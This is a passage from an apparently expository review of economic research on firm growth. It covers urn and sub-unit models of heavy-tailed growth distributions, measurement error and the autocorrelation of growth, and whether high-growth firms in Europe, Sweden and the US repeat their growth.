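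Bottazzi and Secchi computed the growth distribution for 100 firms. With no opportunities to share out and normally distributed shocks, growth is normally distributed. With 100 opportunities, the tails are heavier but the middle still looks normal, and with 10,000 the distribution is almost exactly Laplace. If those 10,000 opportunities were assigned independently, about 95% of firms would get between 80 and 120. With the urn, about one firm in ten gets fewer than ten and barely changes size, and such firms form the distribution's peak. About one in twenty gets more than 300, and these firms form the tails.

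In this model, each opportunity brings a shock that is as likely to be bad as good, so a firm with 300 opportunities may grow or shrink rapidly in a year. Bottazzi and Secchi justify the shocks' zero mean by measuring growth relative to the industry. A nonzero mean would make firms with more opportunities grow faster on average and skew the distribution of growth rates, though Bottazzi and Secchi write that it would only add an industry-wide trend. The model therefore explains symmetric tails only if success in attracting opportunities brings no average gain in size, which fits poorly with the economic story of self-reinforcing success.

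The exact Laplace shape also depends on adding only one ball after each draw. If the urn gains c balls instead, the kurtosis with many firms and opportunities is 3(1 + c). One ball gives 6, the value for a Laplace distribution, and two give 9. Matching the French manufacturers' kurtosis of 25.7 would take between seven and eight balls. The urn can therefore produce tails heavier than Laplace, but only if the modeller chooses the strength of the feedback to match them. Bottazzi and Secchi acknowledge that the feedback is difficult to test directly, because a test would have to examine increasing returns within firms and across the industry together, and so could not single out one hypothesis.

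### Firms built from unequal parts

In the basic urn model, large and small firms have equally volatile growth rates. Other models start from the fact that volatility falls with firm size, and explain both this decline and the heavy tails by what firms are made up of.

Suppose a firm's units (its products, plants or divisions) have shares w₁, w₂, …, w_K of its sales. If unit j grows by r_j per cent, the whole firm grows by

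g = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

Multiplying a random quantity by w multiplies its variance by w², and the variances of independent quantities add up. If the units grow independently and each has variance v, the firm's growth has variance

Var(g) = v(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_K²) = vH

H is the Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration. It equals 1/K if all K units are the same size and approaches 1 if one unit dominates. 1/H is the effective number of units, meaning the number of equal-sized units that would give the same volatility.

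Take two firms with sales of 100 and ten units each, and let every unit's growth have a standard deviation of 0.30.

| | Even firm | Concentrated firm |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of its ten units | 10 each | One of 82, nine of 2 |
| H | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Effective number of units | 10 | 1.5 |
| Standard deviation of growth | 0.095 | 0.247 |

The concentrated firm is 2.6 times as volatile as the other, although both have the same sales and number of units. Pooling the growth rates of firms with such different volatilities therefore produces heavy tails.

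Fu and colleagues explain why firms have such different numbers of units. In their model, the units are products, which appear one at a time. Each new product either starts a new firm or goes to an existing one, and an existing firm's chance of getting it is proportional to the number of products the firm already has. Each product's sales then rise or fall by an independent random percentage, so the growth rate of a firm with K products has a variance of roughly V/K, where V is a constant.

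The power law in their formula follows from this. Growth beyond g is likely only in firms whose growth rates have a standard deviation of about g or more, which means firms with fewer than about V/g² products. If each small number of products is about equally common among firms, the share of firms below that limit is proportional to 1/g², and so is the chance of growth beyond g.

This lottery resembles the urn, but it has the opposite effect on volatility. Moran and Riccaboni (2024) point out in *Compositional Growth Models* that a firm in the urn model becomes more volatile with each shock it receives, while a firm in a sub-unit model becomes less volatile with each unit it adds.

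In the pharmaceutical data, however, firms with a single product are by far the most common, and such a firm grows exactly as its product does. Fu and colleagues accept that the heavy tails of firm growth therefore come from the growth of products. They suggest that products consist of smaller units, such as customers, but had no data to test this. The model thus attributes the most extreme firm growth rates to extreme product growth rates, which it does not explain.

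Their data are more informative about why large firms remain volatile. Product sales are so unequal that a few big products determine a firm's growth. Given the inequality they measured, a firm would need more than 100,000 products for its growth rates to be close to normally distributed.

In a 2011 model of how individual firms affect a national economy, the economist Xavier Gabaix made unequal firm size the main reason that an economy's volatility falls slowly as the number of firms grows. Moran and colleagues apply the same reasoning to units within a firm. If the probability that a unit is larger than x falls as x^(−μ), with μ between 1 and 2, the largest of K units is typically proportional to K^(1/μ), while the firm's total size is proportional to K. The largest unit's share therefore falls only as K^(1/μ − 1), and so does the firm's volatility. With μ = 1.25 the exponent is −0.2, as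 in the data.

In *Statistical models for company growth*, Wyart and Bouchaud let the number of units vary as well, so that a few firms have very many and most have few. They also examined a model by Sutton in which every way of dividing a firm into units is equally likely. In Sutton's model, volatility falls with firm size with an exponent of 0.25, close to the observed value. But they showed that the growth rates of large firms in this model become normally distributed, which contradicts the evidence.

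### Testing the sub-unit models

When units vary greatly in size and firms vary greatly in how many they have, large firms can take several forms. Most have many units and are fairly well diversified. Some have many units but depend on one or two of them, and a few have only a handful of very large units. Moran and colleagues worked out what this implies for the distribution of volatility and compared it with more than a million growth rates of listed American companies.

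Some of the evidence fitted the theory. Average volatility fell from 1.22 in the smallest of 25 size classes to 0.22 in the largest, but once they divided each firm's volatility by the average for its size, the distribution looked much the same in every class, as the theory requires. They also simulated normal growth rates using the volatilities they had measured for individual firms, and the pooled result was close to the real distribution. This match is partly circular, because one extreme year raises a firm's measured volatility, which then makes extreme growth rates more likely in the simulation.

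Three other predictions failed. According to the models, poorly diversified large firms should be fairly common. With μ = 1.25, doubling a volatility threshold far out in the tail should reduce the number of firms above it by a factor of only 2.4. The fitted exponent was about 4.6, which implies a factor of about 24. The models also imply a separate cluster of large firms that are as volatile as a single unit, but Moran and colleagues found no sign of one.

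They then looked at how the averages of volatility squared, cubed and raised to the fourth power change with firm size. High powers give most weight to the most volatile firms. If these were firms with only a few units, whose volatility does not depend on size, all three averages would fall with size at the same rate as the share of such firms, with an exponent of about 0.2. The measured exponents were 0.39, 0.51 and 0.58. This is closer to the pattern expected if all large firms were steadier than small ones, without an exceptional group.

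The last failed prediction is that growth rates adjusted for each firm's own volatility should be normally distributed, especially in large firms. Only the middle of the adjusted distribution follows a normal curve, and it contained a smaller share of growth rates in the largest size class (about 84%) than in the smallest (about 95%).

These failures count against the assumption that a firm's units grow independently. Moran and colleagues suspect that shocks to different units become more correlated as firms get larger, because the units share suppliers, customers and a reputation. If every pair of units has a correlation of ρ, the variance becomes

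Var(g) = v[H + ρ(1 − H)]

For the even firm in the example, a correlation of 0.2 raises the standard deviation from 0.095 to 0.159. Adding more units could not bring it below 0.134, because diversification does not reduce the shared part of the shocks. If that shared part has heavy tails, so does the growth of even the largest firm. Moran and colleagues found some support for this idea in the growth of larger firms, which is more closely correlated with that of the whole economy and of other firms of similar size, but they did not test a complete model.

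Moran and Riccaboni also review a model by Schwarzkopf, Axtell and Farmer in which each unit is replaced every period by a random, occasionally huge, number of new units. A single firm can then change size by several orders of magnitude between periods. Moran and Riccaboni find this unrealistic and prefer models in which each firm's fluctuations are mild and normal and only the differences between firms are large. But heavy tails remain when researchers study firms one at a time, so those models cannot be complete either. Firms seem to differ in volatility and also to have occasional years that are extreme by their own standards.

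### Tents without a special mechanism

Very different assumptions can thus lead to the same shape. In *Scaling behavior in economics: II*, the Boston University physicists Buldyrev, Amaral and colleagues (1997) had already presented another model that produces an exponential distribution of growth rates, along with a hierarchical tree model in which volatility declines slowly with firm size. Coad objects that the group's exponential model assumes a particular mathematical form for the growth process with little justification, which makes it closer to a tautology than to an explanation.

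*Growth-rate distributions at stationarity* (Brigatti, 2026) shows that a tent-shaped distribution of growth rates can arise from few assumptions. The argument applies to any quantity that fluctuates around a stable level, and Brigatti tested it on animal and plant populations. If two measurements are far enough apart in time, they are effectively independent draws from the same distribution of sizes. The growth rate between them is the difference of their logarithms, ln X₂ − ln X₁.

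Suppose X₁ and X₂ are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The negative logarithm of such a number has an exponential distribution, and the difference between two independent exponential quantities has exactly a Laplace distribution. The tent appears without any feedback, indivisible resources or sub-units. If sizes follow a Gamma distribution, a flexible family for positive quantities, growth rates have the density

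P(g) = [Γ(2a)/Γ(a)²] · e^(ag) / (1 + e^g)^(2a)

where a is the shape parameter of the Gamma distribution. This looks like a tent when a is small and is hard to distinguish from a normal curve when a is above 3. Lognormal sizes give growth rates that are exactly normal.

Brigatti concludes that a departure from normality is not, by itself, evidence for any particular process, and recommends these distributions as the benchmark instead of the normal one. This is a fair warning against treating the tent shape as proof of the urn model or of sub-units. But yearly firm growth need not have this trivial explanation. A firm's sales this year lie close to last year's rather than being an independent draw, and under Gibrat's law they do not fluctuate around a stable level.

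The distribution is also too wide. Uniformly distributed sizes give growth rates with a standard deviation of 1.41, compared with 0.234 for the French manufacturers. The Gamma version matches 0.234 only if a is about 37, which makes growth almost perfectly normal, with a kurtosis barely above 3. Brigatti's benchmark therefore can't produce a distribution that is both narrow and tent-shaped, as that of yearly firm growth is.

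### What the models imply for the following year

The models differ more in what they imply about successive years than in the shape of a single year's growth.

| Model | Cause of extreme growth | Growth in the following year |
|---|---|---|
| Coad's discrete resources | One addition forces others | Slower after a spurt |
| Bottazzi and Secchi's urn, refilled each year | Opportunities cluster on a few firms | Unrelated |
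| The same urn, carried over | The same | Direction unrelated, but eventful years follow eventful years |
| Independent sub-units | A few units dominate the firm | Direction unrelated, but some firms stay more volatile than others |
| Brigatti's independent draws | Size is drawn afresh | Strong reversal |

In Coad's model, a firm that has just added a supervisor or a plant has spare capacity, so its next expansion needs no large addition. If a firm with teams of five adds one production worker each period, it never needs to hire a new supervisor in two consecutive periods, and the autocorrelation of its total hiring is −0.2. In the simulations with machines and plants, the autocorrelation of output growth was between −0.08 and −0.15, though only one of the three versions gave a result clearly different from zero.

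In the urn model, winning one opportunity makes a firm more likely to win the next, but only within the same year. Bottazzi and Secchi assume that the assignment is "repeated anew each year", so the urn starts each year with one ball per firm. Each firm's growth rates are therefore independent from year to year. They admit that this is odd, and ask why increasing returns should "disappear during the new year's eve". They suggest that the feedback lasts somewhere between 6 and 36 months and then fades, but they do not model this.

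Coad considers the urn hard to reconcile with the small negative autocorrelation that many studies find. The objection is weaker than it looks, because even an urn that is never emptied would not make growth persistent. A firm with many balls would receive many shocks every year, but each shock would be as likely to reduce its size as to increase it. Growth would therefore have zero autocorrelation, although the size of its swings would persist. Growth would persist only if the urn carried over from year to year and the shocks also increased size on average.

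There is some evidence of this kind of memory. Moran and colleagues calculated how growth over two, three and four years would be distributed if yearly growth rates, adjusted for each firm's volatility, were independent. The actual distributions had heavier tails. Either good years tend to follow good years and bad years tend to follow bad ones, or volatile years tend to cluster together, but the calculation does not show which.

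Brigatti's benchmark, in which firm size is an independent draw each year, implies the strongest reversal. An unusually large size makes growth high that year and low the next. If X₁, X₂ and X₃ are a firm's sizes in three successive years, its growth rates are ln X₂ − ln X₁ and ln X₃ − ln X₂. These share ln X₂ with opposite signs, so their correlation is exactly −0.5. An autocorrelation near zero is enough to rule out this benchmark for yearly firm growth.

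None of these models makes a firm that grew fast likely to grow fast again. Growth in successive years can still be positively correlated when a single large event affects two accounting years. Suppose a firm with sales of 100 buys a rival of the same size halfway through the year. Its accounts include half a year of the rival's sales that year and a full year of them the next, so reported sales go from 100 to 150 to 200. Its growth rate is 0.41 in the first year and 0.29 in the second, although it made only one acquisition. Dosi and colleagues observe that large pieces of growth tend to "stretch over a few consecutive years", which generates some persistence in those firms' records.

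## Does growth this year predict growth next year?

Economists have estimated the autocorrelation of firm growth since the 1960s, and their estimates conflict. The early estimates were high: according to Coad's literature review, Yuji Ijiri and Herbert Simon reported 0.33 for large American firms in a 1967 study, and Ajit Singh and Geoffrey Whittington reported 0.30 for British firms in a 1975 study. Both studies measured growth over periods of four to six years. Later studies of the same kind found much weaker autocorrelation.

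Studies of yearly growth have produced mixed results, even though persistence should be easier to detect over one year than over five, since less changes within a firm. Coad lists positive yearly autocorrelations for listed British companies, German manufacturers and Austrian farms, negative ones for listed Japanese companies and for Italian and French manufacturers, and none for German start-ups or American car makers. *The Size Variance Relationship of Business Firm Growth Rates* (2009) also found no significant autocorrelation in firms' growth. Products grew faster in the first two years after launch, but this pattern disappeared at the firm level.

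Some of the conflict comes from differences in statistical method, in the size of the firms and in the length of the period.

### The average firm and the median firm

Coad's own study covers 10,000 French manufacturers with at least 20 employees from 1996 to 2002. It leaves out firms that merged, made acquisitions or restructured, so acquisitions that straddle two accounting years cannot create false persistence. The regression is

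g(t) = α₀ + α₁s(t−1) + β₁g(t−1) + β₂g(t−2) + β₃g(t−3) + ε(t)

where s is the logarithm of size and g is growth. β₁ measures how growth changes with last year's growth when size and earlier growth are held constant.

Coad estimated the equation by least squares and by least absolute deviations. Least squares minimises the sum of the squared errors and describes the average firm, while least absolute deviations minimises the sum of the errors, ignoring their sign, and describes the median firm. Squaring gives an error of 1.0 a hundred times the weight of an error of 0.1, so when growth rates have heavy tails, a few firms can determine the least-squares result.

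| β₁ for growth in | Sales, least squares | Sales, median | Employees, least squares | Employees, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | −0.214 | −0.050 | −0.111 | 0.0123 |
| 2001 | −0.212 | −0.053 | −0.119 | 0.0045 |
| 2002 | −0.252 | −0.057 | −0.104 | 0.0003 |

If a firm's sales grew by an extra 0.20 last year, its expected growth this year is 0.04 to 0.05 lower, but its median growth is only about 0.01 lower. The reversal therefore occurs mainly among firms with extreme growth.

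Coad confirmed this with quantile regressions, which can estimate the effect of last year's growth on any percentile of this year's growth. An extra 0.10 of sales growth last year lowers this year's median by 0.004, but the 10th and 90th percentiles by about 0.013 each. After an unusually good year, a steep fall becomes more likely and another large rise less likely. The opposite holds after an unusually bad year.

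Quantile regressions can mislead when small firms are more volatile than large ones. *Framing the empirical findings on firm growth* (Capasso, Cefis and Sapio, 2010) showed that large size then appears to protect firms from steep decline and to hold back fast growth, even if it has no effect on typical growth. This difference in volatility cannot explain the reversal, because it would produce coefficients with opposite signs in the two tails, and Coad's are negative in both.

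Coad prefers the median estimates because they are more reliable when errors follow a Laplace distribution. However, a median estimate may be close to zero because most firms barely change size, rather than because their growth is erratic. Capasso and colleagues studied all registered Dutch manufacturers from 1994 to 2004 and found that the median firm, whether small or large, barely changed size from year to year. In Coad's data, the median change in employment was exactly zero in five years out of six, so the small positive coefficients for employment reveal little about firms that were hiring or cutting jobs.

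### Firm size and the length of the period

Sales growth tended to reverse slightly the next year in the smallest French firms and to persist slightly in the largest. When Coad divided the sample into ten groups by 1996 sales, the median coefficient for sales growth was −0.085 in the smallest group and 0.064 in the largest. For employment growth, it was zero in the smallest group and 0.189 in the largest. Reversal after extreme years was also mostly confined to smaller firms. At the 90th percentile of sales growth, the coefficient was −0.143 in the smallest group and close to zero in the largest.

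Sorting firms by their size in a single year can distort such comparisons. A firm in a temporary slump in 1996 will look small that year and then seem to grow fast as it recovers. Coad therefore re-sorted the firms by their average number of employees over the whole period. The contrast remained, with median coefficients for sales of −0.108 in the smallest group and 0.086 in the largest.

Coad suggests that large firms have investment projects that run for several years, while small firms adjust quickly. This would help explain why early studies of large firms found positive autocorrelation, and Coad argues that differences in firm size explain much of the disagreement between later studies. Size cannot explain all of it, because estimates for listed companies, which are mostly large, were positive in Britain and negative in Japan. Age may also matter. Capelleras and Federico (2025) found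 positive autocorrelation among young Spanish firms, whose growth became more erratic as they aged.

The sign of the autocorrelation also depends on the length of the period. The median coefficient for sales growth was 0.013 between the three-year periods 1996–1999 and 1999–2002, and it ranged from 0.004 to 0.031 between two-year periods. Even the highest is only a tenth of the early estimates of 0.3, so longer periods alone do not reproduce them.

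### How errors create false reversals

An error in one year's size figure can make a firm's growth seem to reverse when it does not, because that figure is used to calculate two successive growth rates. If a firm's sales for 2020 are recorded too high, its growth in 2020 looks too fast and its growth in 2021 too slow.

Let the recorded logarithm of size be s(t) + u(t), where u is an error that is independent from year to year. Recorded growth is then

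g*(t) = g(t) + u(t) − u(t−1)

Last year's error enters this year's growth with a minus sign and last year's growth with a plus sign. If true growth is independent from year to year, the autocorrelation of recorded growth is

−σ²ᵤ / (σ²_g + 2σ²ᵤ)

where σ_g is the standard deviation of true growth and σᵤ that of the error. With σ_g = 0.20 and σᵤ = 0.05, this is −0.0025/0.045, or about −0.06. A modest error can thus produce a reversal as large as Coad's median estimates for sales.

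A large delivery that slips from December to January can cause a 5% error in annual sales, which is about 18 days' worth, without anyone making a mistake. Growth also reverses after real but temporary changes, such as a strike or a one-off order, because sales return to their usual level the next year. Such events are larger relative to sales in small firms, which may be one reason their growth reverses more.

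The French regressions fit this explanation. Temporary deviations should produce a clearly negative coefficient on last year's growth, a weaker negative one on growth the year before, and one near zero on growth before that. The least-squares coefficients for sales in 2000 were −0.21, −0.10 and −0.02. A reversal of this size would require deviations with a standard deviation of about 10% of sales. That is implausibly large for errors in official statistics, and much of the reversal is therefore probably real.

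The effect is weaker over longer periods because true growth accumulates while the error does not. In the same example, the autocorrelation between successive three-year periods is −0.0025/0.125, or −0.02. If true growth also persists slightly, the measured autocorrelation can be negative for yearly growth and positive for three-year growth, as in Coad's data.

Rare gross errors distort least-squares estimates the most. If someone drops a zero from a firm's sales in one year, recorded growth is −2.3 that year and 2.3 the next. Ten such mistakes among 10,000 firms would lower an autocorrelation of zero to about −0.10, but would hardly affect the median estimate. Coad looked for such errors and found none.

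### Five European countries

More recent data give even smaller coefficients. Bottazzi, Kang and Tamagni (2022), in *Persistence in firm growth*, studied manufacturers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom from 2010 to 2017. Their single-year samples ranged from about 10,000 firms in the United Kingdom to more than 127,000 in Italy. They measured sales relative to the industry average and estimated the median effect of the previous year's growth separately for each country and year.

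Of the 30 coefficients, 17 were not significantly different from zero at the 5% level. The other 13 lay between −0.052 and 0.027. With the years combined, the estimates were 0.004 for France, 0.005 for Germany, 0.006 for Spain, 0.009 for Italy and −0.010 for the United Kingdom.

A coefficient near zero can hide a nonlinear relationship. Bottazzi and colleagues therefore also ranked firms by growth each year, divided them into ten equal groups (deciles) and recorded where the firms in each decile ended up the following year. The resulting table of probabilities is called a transition matrix. If growth is independent from year to year and all firms draw it from the same distribution, every entry should be 10%.

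Bottazzi and colleagues ranked firms only against others of similar size in the same country and industry, then averaged the resulting tables. They did this because small firms are more volatile. If all firms were ranked together, small firms would crowd into the top and bottom deciles every year and make growth look persistent.

They summarised each table with two indexes. The Shorrocks index depends only on how many firms stay in the same decile. For ten deciles it is

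I_S = (10 − sum of the diagonal entries) / 9

This index is 0 if every firm stays in its decile, 1 under independence and 1.11 if no firm stays. The Bartholomew index is the average number of deciles that firms move, divided by 9, the longest possible move. Under independence firms move 3.3 deciles on average, so the index is 0.367. To find out how much the indexes could differ from their values under independence by chance, Bottazzi and colleagues simulated a million samples of independent growth rates.

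For the 30 combinations of country and year, the Shorrocks index ranged from 0.934 to 0.985, which means that 11% to 16% of firms stayed in the same decile, compared with 10% by chance. The test rejected independence every time. The Bartholomew index ranged from 0.331 to 0.367, which means that firms moved 3.0 to 3.3 deciles on average. Its test rejected independence in all but two cases, both British.

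With samples this large, even tiny departures from independence are highly statistically significant. Sample size also complicates comparisons between countries. Bottazzi and colleagues rank countries by how many standard errors separate each Shorrocks index from its value under independence, which is 1, and Italy comes out as the most persistent. But that number grows with sample size, and the index itself was further from 1 in Germany than in Italy in every year. Their comparison of industries has the same weakness. They find less persistence where productivity is higher, where more firms enter and leave, and where more firms export, but some of these differences may reflect the number of firms in each industry.

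The tables show that firms in the top and bottom deciles were more likely than others to stay in the same decile, but also unusually likely to jump to the opposite extreme. These two tendencies largely cancel out in a linear regression.

Differences in volatility can produce this pattern even if each firm's growth is independent from year to year. In the earlier example of an equal mixture of steady and volatile firms, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.4, most firms in the top quarter in any year are volatile. The following year, 32% of the top quarter will be there again and 32% will be in the bottom quarter. Bottazzi and colleagues compared firms of similar size, but Moran and colleagues found that volatility varies considerably even among these. Such variation lowers both mobility indexes. The European results therefore reject the strong form of Gibrat's law, in which all firms draw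 from one distribution, but they do not show that a firm's own growth depends on its past.

### American manufacturers

Comparing how often firms stay at one extreme of growth with how often they jump to the other helps to separate persistence from volatility. If firms differ only in volatility, those in the top quarter by growth are as likely to fall to the bottom quarter as to stay in the top. Dosi and colleagues published a transition matrix for listed American manufacturers from 1971 to 2011, using quarters instead of tenths.

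| Quarter this year | Bottom next year | Second | Third | Top next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 34.1% | 24.5% | 20.4% | 21.0% |
| Second | 24.6% | 30.1% | 27.3% | 18.0% |
| Third | 20.7% | 27.0% | 29.3% | 23.0% |
| Top | 21.2% | 18.8% | 23.4% | 36.6% |

Of the firms in the top quarter for growth in one year, 36.6% were there again the next year, compared with the 25% expected by chance, and 21.2% fell to the bottom quarter. Volatility alone cannot explain the gap of 15 percentage points between the share that stayed at the top and the share that fell to the bottom. If growth rates were normally distributed, an autocorrelation of about 0.2 would produce this gap.

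Some of this may come from acquisitions, which Coad's sample excludes. An acquisition can raise a firm's recorded growth in two successive years, but comparing growth rates three years apart largely avoids this problem. Of the firms in the top quarter, 30.4% were there again three years later and 24.2% were in the bottom quarter. The gap had shrunk to 6 points, which corresponds to an autocorrelation of about 0.08.

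This is small, but larger than year-to-year carry-over alone would produce. If a fifth of a firm's growth advantage carried over each year, less than a hundredth would remain after three years. The slower decline may reflect small, lasting differences between firms.

Persistence also varies by industry. Among drug companies, 42.6% of the top quarter stayed there the next year and 35.3% were there three years later. For semiconductor makers the figures were 37.2% and 28.2%. All these firms had at least 30 consecutive years of records, so the results may not apply to companies that fail or are taken over sooner.

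### Estimates for single companies

Researchers who pool firms to estimate autocorrelation assume that it is the same for all of them. Dosi and colleagues had long records, so they could instead estimate it separately for each of about 1,100 manufacturers by regressing the firm's growth on its growth the year before.

Short records bias such estimates downwards. The estimate depends on whether a firm's growth was above or below its own average, and that average includes the years in question. An unusually good year raises the average and so makes the other years look worse. If a firm has T independent growth rates with variance σ², each deviation from the firm's average has variance σ²(1 − 1/T), and any two deviations have covariance −σ²/T. Their correlation is therefore

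−1 / (T − 1)

Giving each firm its own average growth rate biases the estimated correlation between one year's growth and the next downward. If the true correlation is zero, the estimate is −0.17 on average with seven years of growth rates and −0.03 with 30 years. Adding more firms does not help, because every firm has the same bias, so a study covering only a few years can find reversal where there is none. Pooled regressions with one average for all firms avoid this bias, but they count lasting differences in firms' average growth as persistence.

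The bias is larger when growth really is persistent. For a true autocorrelation of ρ and T years of records, it is approximately −(1 + 3ρ)/T, so with 30 years of records, the estimate for a firm with a true autocorrelation of 0.30 would average about 0.24.

Despite this downward bias, Dosi and colleagues found many positive coefficients. About 25% of the coefficients differed significantly from zero at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about 5%. About 26% of all coefficients were above 0.3, compared with fewer than 4% if growth were independent. Of the significant coefficients, 93% were above 0.3. With 30 years of data, an estimate has to be beyond roughly ±0.36 to be significant, so the 93% figure shows only that nearly all the significant coefficients were positive.

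Dosi and colleagues conclude that high persistence exists but is rare. However, their estimates have standard errors of up to about 0.18, so the results could reflect moderate persistence in most firms rather than strong persistence in a few. If every firm had a true autocorrelation of 0.25, about a quarter of the estimates would still be above 0.3, and about a quarter would be significant in records of 40 years. Some companies do stand out. The computer maker Digital Equipment had a coefficient of 0.74 (standard error 0.12), which is too high to be a chance departure from 0.25. Among chipmakers, Intel had 0.49 and Texas Instruments 0.07.

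A firm's growth can have a high autocorrelation coefficient even if one good year doesn't lead to another. Suppose a company's growth averages 0.20 during its first 20 years and zero during the next 20, with independent yearly shocks that have a standard deviation of 0.20. Its autocorrelation over the whole 40 years is about 0.2, because fast years cluster in the first half and slow years in the second. Within each half, last year's growth doesn't help predict this year's. A high coefficient also doesn't imply success, since decline can persist too. In the American sample, differences in autocorrelation accounted for only 4% of the variation in firms' long-run growth.

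### What last year's growth adds to a forecast

The American data are the best evidence against independence because they show persistence in the direction of growth, not only in the size of the swings. But even there, last year's growth improves forecasts only slightly. An autocorrelation of 0.2 explains 4% of the variance in next year's growth and reduces the typical forecast error by 2%. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of 0.20, a firm that beat its industry by 0.20 last year should beat it by 0.04 on average this year, with a typical error of almost 0.20. For the largest European coefficient, −0.052, the error would fall by just over 0.1%.

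Firms' growth ranks also persist only weakly. In Dosi and colleagues' matrix, a firm in the top quarter had a 60% chance of growing faster than the median firm the next year. Three years later its chance was 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Bottazzi and colleagues argue that such mobility conflicts with theories in which the fittest firms keep expanding while weaker ones keep shrinking. They also warn that policies aimed at firms already growing will probably have short-lived effects.

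Last year's growth predicts how unusual this year's growth will be nearly as well as it predicts its direction. An American firm in the top quarter for growth one year had a 58% chance of being in either the top or the bottom quarter the next, compared with 50% if growth in the two years were unrelated.

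## Do fast-growing firms repeat their growth?

Growth rates in a population of firms can have an autocorrelation near zero even if a few firms grow fast year after year. To look for such firms, researchers follow high-growth firms, those whose growth passes a stated threshold, and count how many pass it again.

Luck alone produces some repeats. If 10,000 firms draw their growth independently each year, 1,000 of them are in the top tenth in the first year. About 100 of these are there again in the second year, and about ten of those in the third. Over a decade, about 73 of the 10,000 firms will have at least one run of three such years, so finding that many would not be evidence of skill.

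A count of repeaters therefore has to be compared with the number expected by chance. *On the consequences of firm growth* cites a finding that only 69 companies appeared more than once in the first 22 years of *Inc.* magazine's ranking of fast-growing companies, and concludes that high growth is "astonishingly difficult to replicate". But if each year's list were 500 firms picked at random from a million, about 57 firms would appear more than once. If they were picked from 100,000, about 540 would. So 69 could be more or fewer than expected by chance, depending on how many firms were eligible.

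Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, counted how many listed American companies beat the median growth rate several years in a row between 1951 and 1998, and compared the results with chance. On average, 6.3% of surviving firms beat the median for growth in sales per share five years in a row, twice the 3.1% expected by chance. Over ten years, 0.9% did, compared with an expected 0.1%. For earnings, 3.0% of firms beat the median five years in a row, no more than expected by chance. Chan and colleagues point out that a firm can raise its sales by cutting prices or offering easier credit without raising its profits.

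Their figures also imply that longer runs of sales growth were more likely to continue. A firm that had beaten the median once had a 58% chance of doing so again, while a firm with a nine-year run had about a 70% chance. If only last year's growth mattered, the chance would be the same however long the run. The increase suggests lasting differences between firms, but part of it may come from how the firms were selected. Of about 2,900 companies in an average year, 1,265 survived for ten years, and Chan and colleagues compared these survivors with a median that included companies that later disappeared.

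### One-hit wonders and bouncing firms

Daunfeldt and Halvarsson (2015), in *Are high-growth firms one-hit wonders?*, analyzed 432,689 observations of Swedish firms from 1997 to 2008 and concluded that most high-growth firms were one-hit wonders. These firms were very unlikely to repeat their high growth, and their growth rates had been declining in the three years before it.

A slump followed by a recovery would produce this pattern. Suppose a firm shrinks from 20 employees to 12 over three years, then recovers to 21 over the next three. During the recovery it grows by more than 20% a year, enough to meet a common definition of high growth, yet after six years it has gained only one employee. Once it has recovered, it has no reason to keep growing that fast.

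Growth Analysis' *The dynamics of high-growth firms*, a report for a Swedish government agency, covers all private firms in Sweden from 1999 to 2008. It compares employment growth over three years with growth over the preceding three. The correlation was negative, especially for high-growth firms, but these firms were still more likely than most others to grow in the next period, though more slowly than before. The two results are compatible because a negative correlation among high-growth firms means that those with the most extreme growth slowed the most, and they can slow a lot and still outgrow the average firm.

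In *Do some firms persistently outperform?*, Capasso, Cefis and Frenken (2009) used records of all Dutch manufacturers, including the smallest, from 1994 to 2004. Of the firms in the top tenth for employment growth in a given year, 15% had been in the bottom tenth the year before and 11% in the top tenth. Capasso and colleagues conclude that "bouncing" firms, which alternate between very high and very low growth, coexist with a smaller group of persistent outperformers.

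The evidence for bouncing is stronger than the evidence for outperformers. By chance alone, 10% of the top tenth would be there two years running. The actual figure was 11%, so only about one repeater in eleven needs another explanation. Capasso and colleagues also note that 22% of firms in the second-highest tenth had been there the year before. But the figure was 20% to 23% for several tenths in the middle and lower part of the ranking, so this repetition is not specific to fast growth. Many small firms keep the same number of employees from one year to the next, and they may land in the same tenth because their industry's average growth is similar in both years.

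Capasso and colleagues found that bouncing and persistent extreme growth were strongest among firms with fewer than 20 employees and much weaker among large firms. Even so, about 26% of the large firms in the top tenth had come from the top two tenths, compared with 20% by chance, and 13% had come from the bottom tenth. Repeats at the top became slightly more common when Capasso and colleagues removed firms that had made acquisitions or spun off businesses, so acquisitions do not explain them.

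### New firms and the gambler's ruin

Persistence also depends on a firm's age. *Bursting into life* (Coad, Daunfeldt and Halvarsson, 2018) studied the sales of all Swedish limited companies from 1998 to 2008. Growth in new ventures tended to continue from one period to the next, but persistence quickly turned negative as firms got older. According to the working-paper version, it then stayed negative. A sample that mixes new and old firms can therefore show little persistence even if the new firms show a lot of it.

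Coad and colleagues found that every sequence of good and bad years was about equally common among 6,247 British start-ups. They theorize that growth can be random while survival is not because a new firm is like a gambler with a limited stake. Each year's growth is a win or a loss that the owner can do little to control, but the firm closes when its resources run out. A firm that starts with more resources, or wins early, can survive more losses.

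Suppose a firm gains or loses one unit of resources each year with equal probability, and closes when it has none left. Its chance of surviving four years is 37.5% if it starts with one unit, 62.5% with two, and 87.5% with three. Past growth therefore predicts survival, because it adds to the firm's resources, but it does not predict whether the firm will grow the next year.

The British data partly support this theory. Coad and colleagues found that start-up size and growth several years earlier affected a firm's survival, even after controlling for its recent size. In the simplest version of the model, only current resources should matter. But sales are an imperfect measure of resources, and a firm's history may show how much it has saved. In *New Venture Survival and Growth*, Coad, Frankish and colleagues (2012) found that their regressions explained less of the same firms' growth in the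 years after start-up, so growth did not become easier to predict once the firms had a track record.

In the model, survival can also make growth look persistent. A firm that starts with one unit has 16 possible four-year sequences of gains and losses, and it stays open in only six of them. One of those six is four gains in a row, so one survivor in six has an unbroken record of growth, compared with one firm in 16 if no firm ever closed. Real firms also close at a high rate. Anyadike-Danes and Hart (2018), in *All grown up?*, followed 239,000 British firms born in 1998 and found that 90% had closed by age 15.

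The German replication included only firms that survived for five years, but it ranked them against each other, which should remove most of this distortion. Schneck and colleagues recorded whether a firm's sales growth was in the top, middle or bottom third of its start-up cohort each year. Four years of growth give 81 possible sequences, each with a 1.235% probability by chance. In the data, 18,653 firms (2.08%) were in the top third all four years, compared with an expected 11,055. This excess would arise if firms in the top third had a 40% chance of staying there each year, rather than the 33% expected by chance.

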